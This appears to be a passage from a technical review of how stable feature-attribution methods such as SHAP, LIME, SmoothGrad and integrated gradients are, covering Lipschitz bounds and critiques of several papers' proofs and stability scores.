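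Models trained for robustness tend to be smooth, so they suit a linear approximation. Wang and Kong also had to replace ReLU with softplus to compute the bounds. The Hessian of an unmodified ReLU network is zero at almost every input, so the formula would give a bound of zero for its gradient explanation, even right beside a kink.

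## What does a Lipschitz bound guarantee about SHAP, LIME and occlusion?

SHAP, LIME and occlusion compare a model's outputs, not its derivatives, so the Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how much their attributions can change, regardless of the model's curvature.

The function $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$, whose gradient jumps where $x_1 = x_2$, shows the difference. The baseline is $(0, 0)$, and the two inputs are $(1 + \varepsilon, 1)$ and $(1, 1 + \varepsilon)$. At the first input, $x_1$ raises the output by $1 + \varepsilon$ if it is added before $x_2$ and by $\varepsilon$ if it is added after. SHAP averages these two amounts and assigns $x_1$ a value of $0.5 + \varepsilon$.

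| Method | At $(1+\varepsilon, 1)$ | At $(1, 1+\varepsilon)$ | Distance moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP | $(0.5+\varepsilon,\ 0.5)$ | $(0.5,\ 0.5+\varepsilon)$ | $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$ |
| LIME, all four masks with equal weight | $(0.5+\varepsilon,\ 0.5)$ | $(0.5,\ 0.5+\varepsilon)$ | $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$ |
| Occlusion | $(\varepsilon,\ 0)$ | $(0,\ \varepsilon)$ | $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$ |
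| Integrated gradients | $(1+\varepsilon,\ 0)$ | $(0,\ 1+\varepsilon)$ | $\sqrt{2}\,(1+\varepsilon)$ |

The inputs are $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$ apart, and the first three attributions move by exactly that distance. Integrated gradients still jumps because the straight line from the baseline to either input stays on one side of the tie, so the larger feature receives all of the attribution.

The occlusion row also shows a limit of any such bound. The scores hardly change in absolute terms, but the whole attribution shifts from one feature to the other, so in relative terms occlusion is as unstable here as the gradient.

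### The proof for SHAP

Khan and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem about a stability score they call explainer astuteness. For a radius $r$ and a number $\lambda$, it is

$$A_{r,\lambda} = \mathbb{P}\big[\,\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_p \le \lambda\,\|x - x'\|_p \;\big|\; \|x - x'\|_p \le r\,\big],$$

with $x$ and $x'$ drawn from the data. This is the share of nearby pairs for which the attribution moves at most $\lambda$ times as far as the input. The subscript $p$ sets how to measure distance, and $p = 2$ is ordinary distance.

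The proof is simplest for a model that obeys the Lipschitz bound at every input. Subtract the SHAP formula for $x'$ from the one for $x$ and pair up the outputs that share a mask:

$$\phi_i(x) - \phi_i(x') = \sum_S w_S \Big( \big[f(x_{S\cup\{i\}}) - f(x'_{S\cup\{i\}})\big] - \big[f(x_S) - f(x'_S)\big] \Big),$$

where $w_S$ is the weight SHAP gives to the subset $S$. Masking puts the same baseline values into both inputs, so it cannot move them further apart. Each square bracket is therefore at most $L\|x - x'\|_p$ in size, and the two together are at most twice that. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so their weighted average obeys the same limit, and no single score can change by more than $2L\|x - x'\|_p$. A vector of $d$ entries, none larger than $c$, has a length of at most $d^{1/p} c$. Hence

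$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_p \le 2\,d^{1/p} L\,\|x - x'\|_p .$$

SHAP then has an astuteness of 1 at $\lambda = 2 d^{1/p} L$. The same steps give the same constant for occlusion, which scores each feature by the difference between one pair of outputs instead of an average over many pairs. The constant is half as large for RISE, which scores a feature by the model's average output over random masks that keep it, because RISE doesn't subtract one output from another.

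### How loose is the factor?

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. With ordinary distance, the factor in front of $L$ is then $2\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 776. This factor depends on the number of scores, so it falls to 28 if the explanation scores 196 square patches instead of individual input values. The guarantee is still weak for a network whose $L$ may be a large overestimate.

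A better proof cannot remove the factor for occlusion. The original input and the $d$ inputs with one feature missing can lie far apart, so a Lipschitz function can rise near the original while falling near all the others. Every score then changes by almost $2L$ times the distance the input moves.

SHAP cannot behave this way, because each masked output $f(x_S)$ counts in favour of the features in $S$ and against the rest. Write $\Delta_S$ for the change in $f(x_S)$, and measure the attribution's movement along a direction $a$, a vector of length 1. Collecting the terms for each subset gives

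$$a \cdot \big(\phi(x) - \phi(x')\big) = \sum_S \frac{\Delta_S}{\binom{d}{|S|}} \big(\bar a_S - \bar a_{\text{rest}}\big).$$

Here $\bar a_S$ is the mean of the entries of $a$ that belong to $S$, and $\bar a_{\text{rest}}$ is the mean of the others, with an empty mean counted as zero. The binomial coefficient is the number of subsets of the same size, so each size $k$ contributes an average over its subsets. For most subsets the two means nearly cancel. Their root-mean-square difference is at most $\sqrt{d/((d-1)\,k(d-k))}$, and adding this up over $k = 1, \dots, d-1$ gives less than $\pi\sqrt{d/(d-1)}$. The full set of features adds at most $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the empty set adds nothing because the baseline does not change. So for exact SHAP and ordinary distance,

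$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\| \le \Big(\pi\sqrt{\tfrac{d}{d-1}} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\Big)\, L\,\|x - x'\| .$$

For the photograph, the factor is about 3.14 instead of 776. Estimating SHAP from a sample of subsets adds sampling error.

### Smooth on the data, steep on masked inputs

Khan and colleagues state their theorem for a model that is probabilistically Lipschitz on the data, with failure rate $\alpha$. But the proof also needs the bound to hold for masked inputs, which the dataset doesn't contain.

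They address this with a lemma that puts the failure rate on masked inputs at some $\beta \ge \alpha$, where $\beta$ approaches $\alpha$ if exact zeros are rare in the data. However, the proof counts a masked input as a failure only if the original input was one. This assumes that masking never creates a new failure, which is the point in doubt.

A small example shows that the gap matters. Suppose both features always lie between 1 and 2, and the model is

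$$f(x) = \max(0,\, 1 - x_2)\,\sin(1000\,x_1).$$

The output is zero for every input in the data, so the model satisfies the condition with $\alpha = 0$ and any positive $L$. No input contains a zero, so $\beta$ should equal $\alpha$ and the SHAP scores should be constant. But when $x_2$ is set to zero, the output depends on $\sin(1000\,x_1)$. The SHAP attribution is therefore $\tfrac12\sin(1000\,x_1)$ for the first feature and $-\tfrac12\sin(1000\,x_1)$ for the second, and it can change about 700 times as fast as the input.

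The same function is a counterexample to the occlusion theorem, which Khan and colleagues say needs no additional assumption. Their proof assumes "without loss of generality" that the model's output differs more between the original inputs than between the masked inputs, but here the first difference is zero and the second is not. Both theorems hold if the model also satisfies the Lipschitz bound on every input that masking can produce. A smoothness estimate from the data alone does not establish this.

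### Networks with a cap on their slope

In their main experiment, Khan and colleagues trained a four-layer network with Gouk and colleagues' method, which rescales a layer's weights after any training step that pushes that layer's Lipschitz constant above a set limit. They compared a tight limit, a loose limit and no limit on three simulated datasets, two small real ones (rice grain measurements and telescope signals), MNIST and CIFAR-10. For SHAP, RISE and CXPlain (which is related to occlusion), astuteness reached 1 at a smaller $\lambda$ when the limit was tighter.

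The result agrees with the theory, but three features of the experiment weaken it:

- The radius $r$ was the median distance between training points, so half of all pairs counted as "nearby". The scores say little about changes too small to see.
- Astuteness depends on scale, so a tight limit may raise it simply by shrinking the outputs.
- For the neural networks, the SHAP scores came from a gradient-based approximation, and the theorem covers only exact SHAP.

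The tight limit also lowered test accuracy from 97.6% to 80.9% on MNIST and from 49.7% to 32.8% on CIFAR-10. The loose limit lowered it by less than one percentage point on each dataset.

Khan and colleagues also compared SHAP with LIME on four datasets from a public benchmark. LIME had higher astuteness on all four when the model was a neural network, but SHAP did on three of them when the model was a logistic regression. So which method is more stable can depend on the model, although differences in the scale of the scores may explain some of the reversal.

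### How the features are removed

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, avoid the problem with masked inputs by assuming that the Lipschitz bound holds over the whole input space. They then ask how the guarantee depends on what replaces a missing feature. They consider three choices:

- A fixed baseline puts in the same value every time.
- Marginal sampling draws replacements from the whole dataset and averages the outputs.
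- Conditional sampling draws only replacements that fit the features still in place. If a record keeps a height of 1.9 metres, the missing weight comes from people of about that height.

With a baseline or marginal sampling, the replacements do not depend on the input. Two inputs therefore get the same replacements, and the output for any set of kept features has the same Lipschitz constant $L$ as the model. With conditional sampling, moving the input also changes the distribution of the replacements. Lin and colleagues measure that change by the total variation distance, which is half the area between two probability curves. If this distance grows by at most $M$ per unit of input change, and the model's output never exceeds $B$ in size, the constant becomes

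$$L + 2BM .$$

For normally distributed features, they show that $M$ can be set to half the square root of the difference between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the inverse covariance matrix. The table applies this to two features with variance 1, taking $L = B = 1$.

| Correlation of the two features | $M$ | $L + 2BM$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 2.15 |
| 0.9 | 1.54 | 4.08 |
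| 0.99 | 4.99 | 10.97 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

The last row is misleading. If the two features are always equal, conditional sampling replaces the missing one with an exact copy of the other, and the constant is at most $\sqrt{2}\,L$. The bound in the table is infinite because it uses total variation distance, which puts two single-point distributions at the maximum distance of 1 however close the points are. A measure of how far the replacements move would give the finite answer. Lin and colleagues noticed that the attributions in their test were far steadier than one would expect from the infinite bound, but they blame an inequality they used to estimate $M$ rather than the distance itself.

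But conditional sampling is better at giving similar scores to models that behave alike on the data. Lin and colleagues built two logistic regressions with coefficients $(5, 0, 3, 1)$ and $(0, 5, 3, 1)$ for data in which the first two features are identical, so the models agree on every input the data can contain. Conditional sampling gave them nearly the same SHAP scores, while using a baseline or marginal sampling could give very different ones. Slack and colleagues had already used this weakness to build models that hide their reliance on sensitive features from LIME and SHAP.

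Lin and colleagues then multiply by a second factor for how a method combines the outputs. This factor is $2\sqrt{d}$ for both SHAP and occlusion, as in Khan and colleagues' theorem. They also compute a different norm, which bounds the change in the attribution in terms of the combined size of the output changes over all masks. With this norm, the factor is $\sqrt{2/d}$ for SHAP and $\sqrt{d+1}$ for occlusion, which fits the finding above that averaging over many subsets makes the scores more stable.

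Experiments tested the advice to lower $L$ by training networks with increasing weight decay on wine-quality records, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, then adding random perturbations to the inputs. SHAP scores changed less as weight decay rose, and on the wine data this was true for all three ways of removing features. Accuracy changed little except on the ImageNet subset, where heavy decay could reduce it.

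This is better evidence than the capped networks provide. Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison using correlations between attributions, which ignore scale, and reported similar results. Because the wine records have only 11 features, the researchers could also compute those SHAP scores exactly from all 2,048 subsets. However, weight decay lowers an upper bound on $L$, not necessarily $L$ itself.

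### Which version of LIME?

LIME fits its linear formula by weighted least squares, so each coefficient is a weighted sum of the model's outputs on the masked copies. Lin and colleagues point out that the weights in this sum depend on the masks and on how much each copy counts in the fit, not on the model. A bound on the model's slope therefore also gives a bound for LIME, with a constant that depends on these settings. They give no simple formula for the constant because LIME's usual weighting is hard to analyse.

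The guarantee does not cover every version of LIME, no matter how smooth the model is. For data in tables, LIME can first sort each feature into bins, such as ages 30 to 39. Khan and colleagues note that two inputs in the same bins then get the same explanation, while two inputs on either side of a bin edge can get completely different ones, however close they are.

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) studies C-LIME, a version of LIME without masks or bins. C-LIME adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times, records the outputs, and fits a linear model to them, weighting all samples equally. With unlimited samples, the coefficients are the covariance between the noisy inputs and the outputs, divided by $\sigma^2$. Stein's lemma shows that this equals the average gradient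 over the same noise, which is what SmoothGrad estimates, so the two methods converge to the same attribution.

This explains why SmoothGrad has a guarantee that the raw gradient lacks. SmoothGrad averages derivatives, but one could compute the same attribution from the model's outputs alone, so a limit on the model's slope is enough to give the guarantee. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the attribution moves at most $G/(2\sigma)$ times as far as the input, where $G$ is the model's largest gradient norm. The number of features does not appear in the bound.

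However, their constant is too small. When $G = 1$, it implies that SmoothGrad can move at most $0.5/\sigma$ times as fast as the input. But SmoothGrad moves $0.80/\sigma$ times as fast for $f(x) = |x|$ at zero, and reaches $0.56/\sigma$ for the maximum of $x_1$ and $x_2$ at a tie. The proof uses the total variation distance between two Gaussians where it should use the area between their curves, which is twice as large. Using the exact area gives a valid bound of $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,G/\sigma$, or about $0.80\,G/\sigma$, which the absolute value function attains. The corrected bound still grows with the slope and shrinks as the noise gets wider.

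The bound applies to the average over infinitely many noise samples, but real explanations use a finite number. Agarwal and colleagues tested small networks on simulated points, company bankruptcies and online shopping sessions, comparing each input's explanation with those of ten close neighbours. The differences shrank towards zero as the number of samples grew, and SmoothGrad levelled off after about 200 samples. On the bankruptcy data, narrower noise gave steady explanations with fewer samples, although the bound is weaker for narrow noise. This is probably because most of the variation comes from sampling error when there are few samples, and that error is smaller when the noise is narrow, since outputs and gradients vary less over a small neighbourhood.

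### Bounds, scores and shortcuts for comparing methods

*Probabilistic Lipschitzness and the Stable Rank for Comparing Explanation Models* (Simpson, Millar and colleagues, 2024) gives astuteness bounds for integrated gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad. For SmoothGrad, for example, two gradients differ by at most $2L$, so two averages of gradients do too. Dividing this bound by $m$, the smallest distance between two data points, gives $\lambda = 2L/m$.

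This bound is never tighter than the ceiling of $2L$. It allows the attributions of two inputs a distance $s$ apart to differ by $2Ls/m$, and $s$ is at least $m$, the smallest distance between any two inputs in the dataset. As a dataset grows, its closest points tend to get closer, and the constant $2L/m$ grows without limit. The constant for integrated gradients also has $m$ in the denominator, and the maximum example shows why a bound on slope alone cannot improve it. The LIME proof bounds the wrong quantity, which is how much the output of one fitted linear model differs between two inputs. LIME fits a new model for each input, and the attribution is that model's list of coefficients.

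Simpson and colleagues also propose a score, normalised astuteness, to avoid choosing $\lambda$. They raise $\lambda$ until astuteness reaches 1, rescale the $\lambda$ axis so that this point falls at 1, and take the area under the astuteness curve. A larger area is supposed to mean a more stable method.

For each pair of inputs, let $R$ be the attribution's change divided by the input's change. Astuteness at $\lambda$ is the share of pairs with $R \le \lambda$, so the area works out as

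$$1 - \frac{\text{mean of } R}{\text{maximum of } R} .$$

Outliers raise the score. SHAP for $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ with a zero baseline always moves as far as the input, so every ratio is 1 and the score is 0, the worst possible. If 99% of pairs had a ratio of 1 and the other 1% had a ratio of 100, the score would be 0.98. SHAP scored above integrated gradients on all 12 networks that Simpson and colleagues trained on three datasets, but this doesn't show that SHAP was steadier. Their other measurement, the average of the worst local ratio, is more persuasive. On one of the datasets, it was 0.04 for SHAP and 1.20 for integrated gradients.

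Since $L$ is hard to compute, they suggest the stable rank as an easier-to-compute indicator of explanation stability. They stack a network layer's outputs for all the training points into a matrix $X$ and define its stable rank as $\|X\|_F / \|X\|_2$, which is 1 if all the outputs lie along one direction and higher if they spread over several. They expect a network with a higher stable rank to have a higher Lipschitz constant and less stable explanations.

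The indicator cannot track $L$ in general. Doubling every output doubles $L$ but leaves the stable rank unchanged. The experimental support consists of three pairs of small networks:

| Networks | Stable rank | Normalised astuteness of integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| XOR, ReLU and tanh | 1.68 and 1.15 | 0.76 and 0.86 |
| Iris, 8 and 16 layers | 1.294 and 1.297 | 0.97 and 0.89 |
| MNIST, 2 and 4 layers | 2.91 and 2.52 | 0.72 and 0.68 |

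The first pair fits the hypothesis. In the second, the stable ranks barely differ, so they do little to explain the gap. The MNIST scores in the last column come from a separate comparison in the same paper. If that comparison used the same networks, the one with the lower stable rank had the less stable explanations, the opposite of what Simpson and colleagues expect. Their own evidence for MNIST consists of explanations of two handwritten zeros, and their text mixes up which network has the higher stable rank.

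### What a large constant does not prove

Even a valid and tight bound is only an upper limit on instability. For example, $x_1 + x_2$ has a Lipschitz constant of about 1.4, while $x_1 + x_2 + 100\max(0,\, x_1 - 10)$ has one of about 101. With a zero baseline, the two functions have identical SHAP, LIME and occlusion scores for every input whose first feature is below 10, because they are equal at those inputs and at all their masked copies.

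If the model has a steep slope at the input, a small change to the input can move the SHAP scores a lot. The scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, so if the output changes by some amount, the attribution must move by at least that amount divided by $\sqrt{d}$. But this movement reflects a real change in the prediction. We cannot tell from the slope whether scores also shift between features while the prediction stays the same.

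Khan and colleagues' measurements show that a weak guarantee can provide little information. On one simulated dataset, they estimated the smoothness of four classifiers, derived a lower bound on the area under each astuteness curve, and compared each bound with the area they observed for SHAP.

| Classifier | Guaranteed area | Observed area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Four-layer network | 0.48 | 0.97 |
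| Two-layer network | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| Support vector machine | 0.18 | 0.95 |

The guarantees differ by a factor of five, while the observed areas differ by about 5%.

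## Does a changed explanation mean a bad explanation?

An attribution can change greatly between two inputs because the explanation method is erratic or because the model depends on different features at each input, as the decision tree does for inputs on either side of a split. Stability scores count the change as a defect in both cases, and the attributions alone are not enough to determine the cause.

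### A constant model and a rescaled one

A model that returns 3 for every input gets perfect scores on max-sensitivity and infidelity. The input gradient, SHAP and the other methods assign zero to every feature at every input, so max-sensitivity is zero. Infidelity is also zero, because zero attributions correctly predict that no perturbation will change the output. The explanations are correct even though the model is useless. Training that merely flattens a model can therefore improve both scores.

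Scale causes a similar problem. Multiplying a model $f$ by a positive number $c$ multiplies the gradient's max-sensitivity by $c$, as we have seen. It multiplies infidelity by $c^2$, because both terms inside the square contain the factor:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{\top} c\,\phi(x) - c\,(f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big] = c^2\, \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi(x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big].$$

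So raw infidelity scores are no more comparable between models than max-sensitivities are. When infidelity and max-sensitivity improve together, the same shrinkage may explain both improvements.

Dividing each attribution by its own length cancels $c$, but it can make a negligible change look large when the model is almost flat. For example, the gradient of $f(x) = 0.000001 \max(x_1, x_2)$ jumps by only about 0.0000014 where $x_1 = x_2$, but the normalised gradient turns by 90 degrees. Both numbers are accurate, but the normalised one better reflects what a person sees in a saliency map, because plotting software usually stretches the scores to fill the colour range.

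### Dividing by the change in the model

In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) argue that an explanation should vary where the model's behaviour varies. They trained a small network to separate points on two circles. All the points they sampled near a test input received the same label, but some had hidden-layer values much closer to those of the other class. Comparing changes in attributions only with distances between inputs ignores this difference.

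They propose three *relative stability* scores, which share a numerator. Call it $E$, the relative change in the attribution, $\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\| / \|\phi(x)\|$.

| Score | What $E$ is divided by |
| --- | --- |
| Relative input stability (RIS) | Relative change in the input |
| Relative representation stability (RRS) | Relative change in the values of a hidden layer |
| Relative output stability (ROS) | Absolute change in the logits, the raw class scores |

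Each score is the maximum over nearby inputs with the same predicted label, and a higher value means a less stable explanation. A small floor under the denominator prevents division by zero. (Agarwal and colleagues compute relative changes entry by entry and then take the length. Using total lengths, as here, keeps one feature with a score near zero from dominating the result.)

The Lipschitz constant of a layer links the first two scores. If the layer $h$ has the constant $L_h$, then $\|h(x) - h(x')\| \le L_h \|x - x'\|$. Dividing $E$ by each side and converting to relative changes gives

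$$\text{RIS} \le L_h\, \frac{\|x\|}{\|h(x)\|}\, \text{RRS}.$$

Agarwal and colleagues print the fraction upside down, although the preceding line of their proof is correct. For $h(x) = x/10$, the relative changes in input and layer are equal, so RIS and RRS must be equal, but the printed formula would make RIS at most a hundredth of RRS. Applying the same step to the whole network, with Lipschitz constant $L$, gives $\text{RIS} \le L\,\|x\|\,\text{ROS}$.

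The explanation method enters the inequality only through $E$, which is the same on both sides, so the inequality holds for SHAP, gradients and even random numbers. It therefore doesn't prove that less sensitive models have steadier explanations. It only replaces one denominator with another, so lowering $L$ could lower RIS or raise ROS. Agarwal and colleagues compared the bound with measurements for six methods and a set of random scores, and found no violations. Since a correct version of the bound can't be violated, the comparison tests the calculation rather than the explanations.

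The scores differ in what they can detect, and the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ shows how far apart they can be. It equals $x_2 + \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2)$, so a network can compute it with one hidden unit. When the input changes from $(1.01, 1)$ to $(1, 1.01)$, the gradient changes from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ and $E$ is 1.41.

- The input changes by 1%, so RIS is about 142. This records a large change but gives no hint of its cause.
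- Before its ReLU, the hidden unit goes from 0.01 to −0.01, a relative change of 200%, so RRS is only 0.71. The model has switched from one feature to the other, and this score takes the switch into account.
- The output does not change at all, so ROS is as high as the floor under its denominator allows.

RRS gives the most sensible answer here, but it depends on the choice of layer. If the chosen layer changes in ways that don't affect later layers, RRS will be low even if the attribution should not have changed. ROS has another problem because it uses the absolute change in the logits. Multiplying the logits by ten divides ROS by ten, so larger class scores make explanations look more stable, whereas with max-sensitivity they make explanations look less stable.

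Agarwal and colleagues applied the scores to classifiers trained on German credit records, bail decisions and census data, using 100 test points per dataset and 50 perturbations of each point. SmoothGrad was the most stable method by RRS and ROS, ahead of the others by 12.7% on average.

### Splitting the change in two

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, split the change in an attribution into a part that follows the model's output and a part that comes from how the method divides credit. They treat an attribution as a way of sharing out the change in output along the path from baseline to input:

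$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 w_i(t)\, \dot f(t)\, dt .$$

Here $\dot f(t)$ is the rate at which the output changes along the path, and $w_i(t)$ is the share that goes to feature $i$. The shares add up to 1. When the input moves slightly, the product rule gives

$$\Delta\phi_i \approx \int_0^1 w_i\, \Delta \dot f\, dt + \int_0^1 \Delta w_i\, \dot f\, dt .$$

The first integral is the *model response*. Summed over all features, it equals the change in the total credit, $f(x) - f(x')$, where $x'$ is the baseline. The second integral is the *weight variation*. The shares add up to 1 before and after the move, so their changes add up to zero, and this integral only shifts credit between features.

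Their own method, ERIG, makes each share proportional to $\exp(g_i^2/\tau)$, where $g_i$ is the derivative with respect to feature $i$. A high temperature $\tau$ pushes the shares towards equality. For a model with Lipschitz constant $L$ and curvature at most $K$, a baseline at distance $D$ and a small perturbation of length $s$, they derive two bounds:

$$\text{model response} \le \big(L + \tfrac12 K D\big)\, s, \qquad \text{weight variation} \le \frac{L^2 K D}{2\tau}\, s .$$

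Raising $\tau$ reduces only the bound on weight variation. In their view, the model response is the change a faithful method should reflect. They don't dismiss the weight variation as noise, because it also contains the information that distinguishes features.

In the maximum example with a baseline of zero, the output rises at the same rate along the paths to $(1.01, 1)$ and $(1, 1.01)$, so the model response is zero. The whole jump in integrated gradients is therefore weight variation, even though the model has switched features. At $\tau = 3$, the value Myana and colleagues found effective across several models, ERIG gives the larger feature 58% of the credit and the smaller one 42%, so its attribution moves by 0.24 instead of 1.43. But the split is the same at $(5, 1)$, where setting $x_2$ to zero would not change the output, so ERIG gains stability here by giving credit to a feature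 the model isn't using.

Their measurements also show how much the choice of score matters. The table gives results for ResNet101, an image classifier, averaged over 100 ImageNet photographs with 50 random perturbations each. The IDGI method sets the shares in proportion to squared gradients.

| Method | Max-sensitivity | Relative input stability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 0.687 | 30.3 |
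| SmoothGrad | 0.139 | 102.3 |
| IDGI | 0.010 | 18.7 |
| ERIG | 0.000086 | 1.07 |

By max-sensitivity, ERIG is about 8,000 times as stable as integrated gradients. By relative input stability, it is only 28 times as stable, so most of the first figure probably comes from ERIG's scores being much smaller. SmoothGrad looks five times as stable as integrated gradients by one measure but less than a third as stable by the other.

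ERIG did about as well as the best alternative on tests that insert or delete pixels in order of their scores, with an average lead of 0.44%. However, those tests use only the ranking. At any point on the path, ERIG ranks features in the same order as IDGI, no matter how equal the shares become, so we should expect similar results.

### Comparing inputs with similar outputs

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, want a stability score that does not depend on how well the model was trained. They point out that small input perturbations often change a model's output considerably. In one example, uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel changed the predicted label about half the time, and noise of up to 0.06 changed it 85% of the time. They therefore compare an image's attribution only with those of images that receive a similar logit for the predicted class, and report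 the average distance.

To find such images, they trained a separate generator for each photograph, using about 1,500 copies of it as training data. They tested eight attribution methods on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, with one well-trained and one badly trained model for each dataset. The badly trained models had one or two passes through the data and reached accuracies of 69% on the digits, 57% on CIFAR-10 and 77% on the X-rays, compared with 99%, 84% and 95% for the well-trained models.

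Their score ranked the methods in the same order for both models on every dataset, but an older score, which compares each input with training images close to it, did not. On CIFAR-10, the older score ranked integrated gradients last for the well-trained model and fourth for the badly trained one. On the X-rays, guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient that blocks negative signals) fell from third to last.

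Kiourti and colleagues conclude that their score isolates the weaknesses of the method from those of the model. The constant order is weak evidence for this because they use raw distances, which make methods that always produce small scores look stable for every model. A method's stability may also depend on the model. Khan and colleagues, for example, found LIME more stable than SHAP for neural networks but not for most logistic regressions.

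These experiments also define "similar output" loosely. The logits can differ by up to 5, which can change the odds between two classes by a factor of about 150. The printed training formula seems to have the condition backwards, because its penalty is zero only when the logit has fallen by at least the permitted amount. This may be a misprint, since the plots show logits within the limit.

Even identical outputs would not be enough. The two inputs in the maximum example have the same output but depend on different features. A score that compares only such pairs counts a correct change of explanation as a fault. (Kamath and colleagues deal with a different fault, comparisons that are too strict about the exact position of a highlight.)

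In *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, Tan instead checks whether the same parts of an image affect both the prediction and the explanation. The test masks random regions 5,000 times and records how much the model's confidence and the explanation change. It then ranks the regions by their effect on confidence and by their effect on the explanation, and correlates the two rankings. Most methods scored above 0.6 on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, DeepLIFT scored highest, at 0.35, while layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit backwards through the network, fell from 0.61 on the digits to −0.01.

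An attribution that never changes can't do well on this test just by being stable, though sometimes it should do well. For a linear model, the correct gradient is the same at every input, even though masking a region changes the output. The test then has no change in the explanation to compare, so a low score would not mean the gradient was wrong.

### When useful advice has to jump

People also use attributions as advice. Someone whose loan application was rejected wants to know what to change to get approved. Researchers call a workable way of changing the decision *recourse*. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that providing recourse can conflict with stability for any attribution method.

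The theorem concerns a user who can move the input by at most some distance and wants a sufficient improvement in the output. An attribution provides recourse if, whenever such an improvement is within reach, moving some distance in the attribution's direction achieves it. The attribution's magnitude doesn't matter, and any successful direction is enough. Under mild conditions on the possible inputs, there is always a continuous model for which no attribution can both provide recourse and vary continuously with the input. This holds for any nontrivial definition of improvement that depends only on the old and new outputs.

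The simplest example is $f(x) = x^2$. Suppose users can move by at most 1 and need to raise the output by at least 1/2. Moving right by 1 raises it by $2x + 1$, which is enough if $x \ge -1/4$. By symmetry, moving left is enough if $x \le 1/4$. So the attribution must be negative for users below −1/4, who must move left, and positive for users above 1/4, who must move right. If it is continuous, it must equal zero somewhere in between. A user at that point could succeed by moving either way, but the attribution gives no direction. The input gradient and SmoothGrad both equal $2x$ for this function, so they fail at $x = 0$.

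A smoother model would not help, because this one already has a constant curvature of 2 and no kinks. Lowering its sensitivity can remove the conflict, but it does so by leaving users without recourse. This happens when the Lipschitz constant times the distance users can move is less than the improvement they need. The condition then places no constraint on the attribution, so even one that never changes satisfies it.

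Fokkema and colleagues found the same failure in an automatic check of profile pictures. The check computes the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and of the background, and rejects pictures with too little contrast. For one rejected picture, LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all gave flat maps that did not show how to increase the contrast, although darkening the background would have worked.

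The theorem limits how well attributions can serve as advice, but they can still describe the model correctly. For example, the slope of $x^2$ at $x = 0$ is zero, so a gradient of zero is correct there. The conflict between recourse and continuity also doesn't affect every model. Fokkema and colleagues show that if the acceptable inputs form a convex region, as they do for linear classifiers, pointing each user to the nearest acceptable input provides recourse and is continuous.

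For other models, the nearest acceptable input can change abruptly. If everyone inside a circle wants to get out by the shortest route, two people on opposite sides of the centre should go in opposite directions, even if they stand close together. At the centre itself, all directions are tied. Such ties may occur at very few points, but everyone near one has a close neighbour who gets very different advice. Fokkema and colleagues suggest returning all the workable directions instead of one, because the set of options can vary smoothly even when the best option doesn't. They also suggest explaining the decision through more abstract features in which the model is linear.

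### A different model after retraining

Retraining a model can also change its explanations. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study this for rankings of features by their overall importance to a model, measured, for example, by the average size of their SHAP scores. They call a ranking stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce. This property is unrelated to small changes in the input.

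They prove that when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be at once faithful to each model, stable across models and complete, with no ties. Suppose one training run produces a credit model that relies more on income than on the debt-to-income ratio, and another run produces a model that does the reverse. A complete ranking has to put one feature first, say income. If the ranking is also stable, it puts income first for both models, which is unfaithful to the second.

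The proof is short because it assumes that training can produce two such models. How often it does so is harder to determine, but Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Many of their experiments use gradient-boosted trees, whose output is a step function with no finite Lipschitz constant, so the smoothness bounds do not apply to those models.

Smooth models can also have different explanations even when their predictions match. If two features are always equal in the data, $f(x) = x_1$ and $f(x) = x_2$ make identical predictions on that data. Both have a Lipschitz constant of 1 and zero curvature, but their gradients rank the features in opposite orders.

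Limiting the slope helps a little. Models of the form $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ all make those same predictions. Capping the Lipschitz constant at 0.75 keeps both weights between about 0.32 and 0.68, so the scores can't differ as much, but either feature can still rank first. Only the lowest possible constant, 0.71, forces the weights to be equal, and then the features tie.

Caraker and colleagues also recommend accepting ties. They average the SHAP importances from independently trained models and report that, with at least 25 models, fewer than 1% of comparisons between two features change order. The average describes which features models of this kind tend to use, but it may not be faithful to the deployed model.

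Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) score the two kinds of stability separately in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*. One score measures how much an explanation changes under small input noise, and the other measures how much it changes between training checkpoints or retrained models. Both equal $1/(1 + \Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average change in the explanation. If $\Delta$ is an ordinary distance, shrinking the attributions raises both scores, so the rescaling problem remains. With that distance, the gradient explanations of the models $x_1$ and $x_2$ score 1 for input noise, but 0.41 when retraining replaces one model with the other.

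## What does adversarial training do to gradient explanations?

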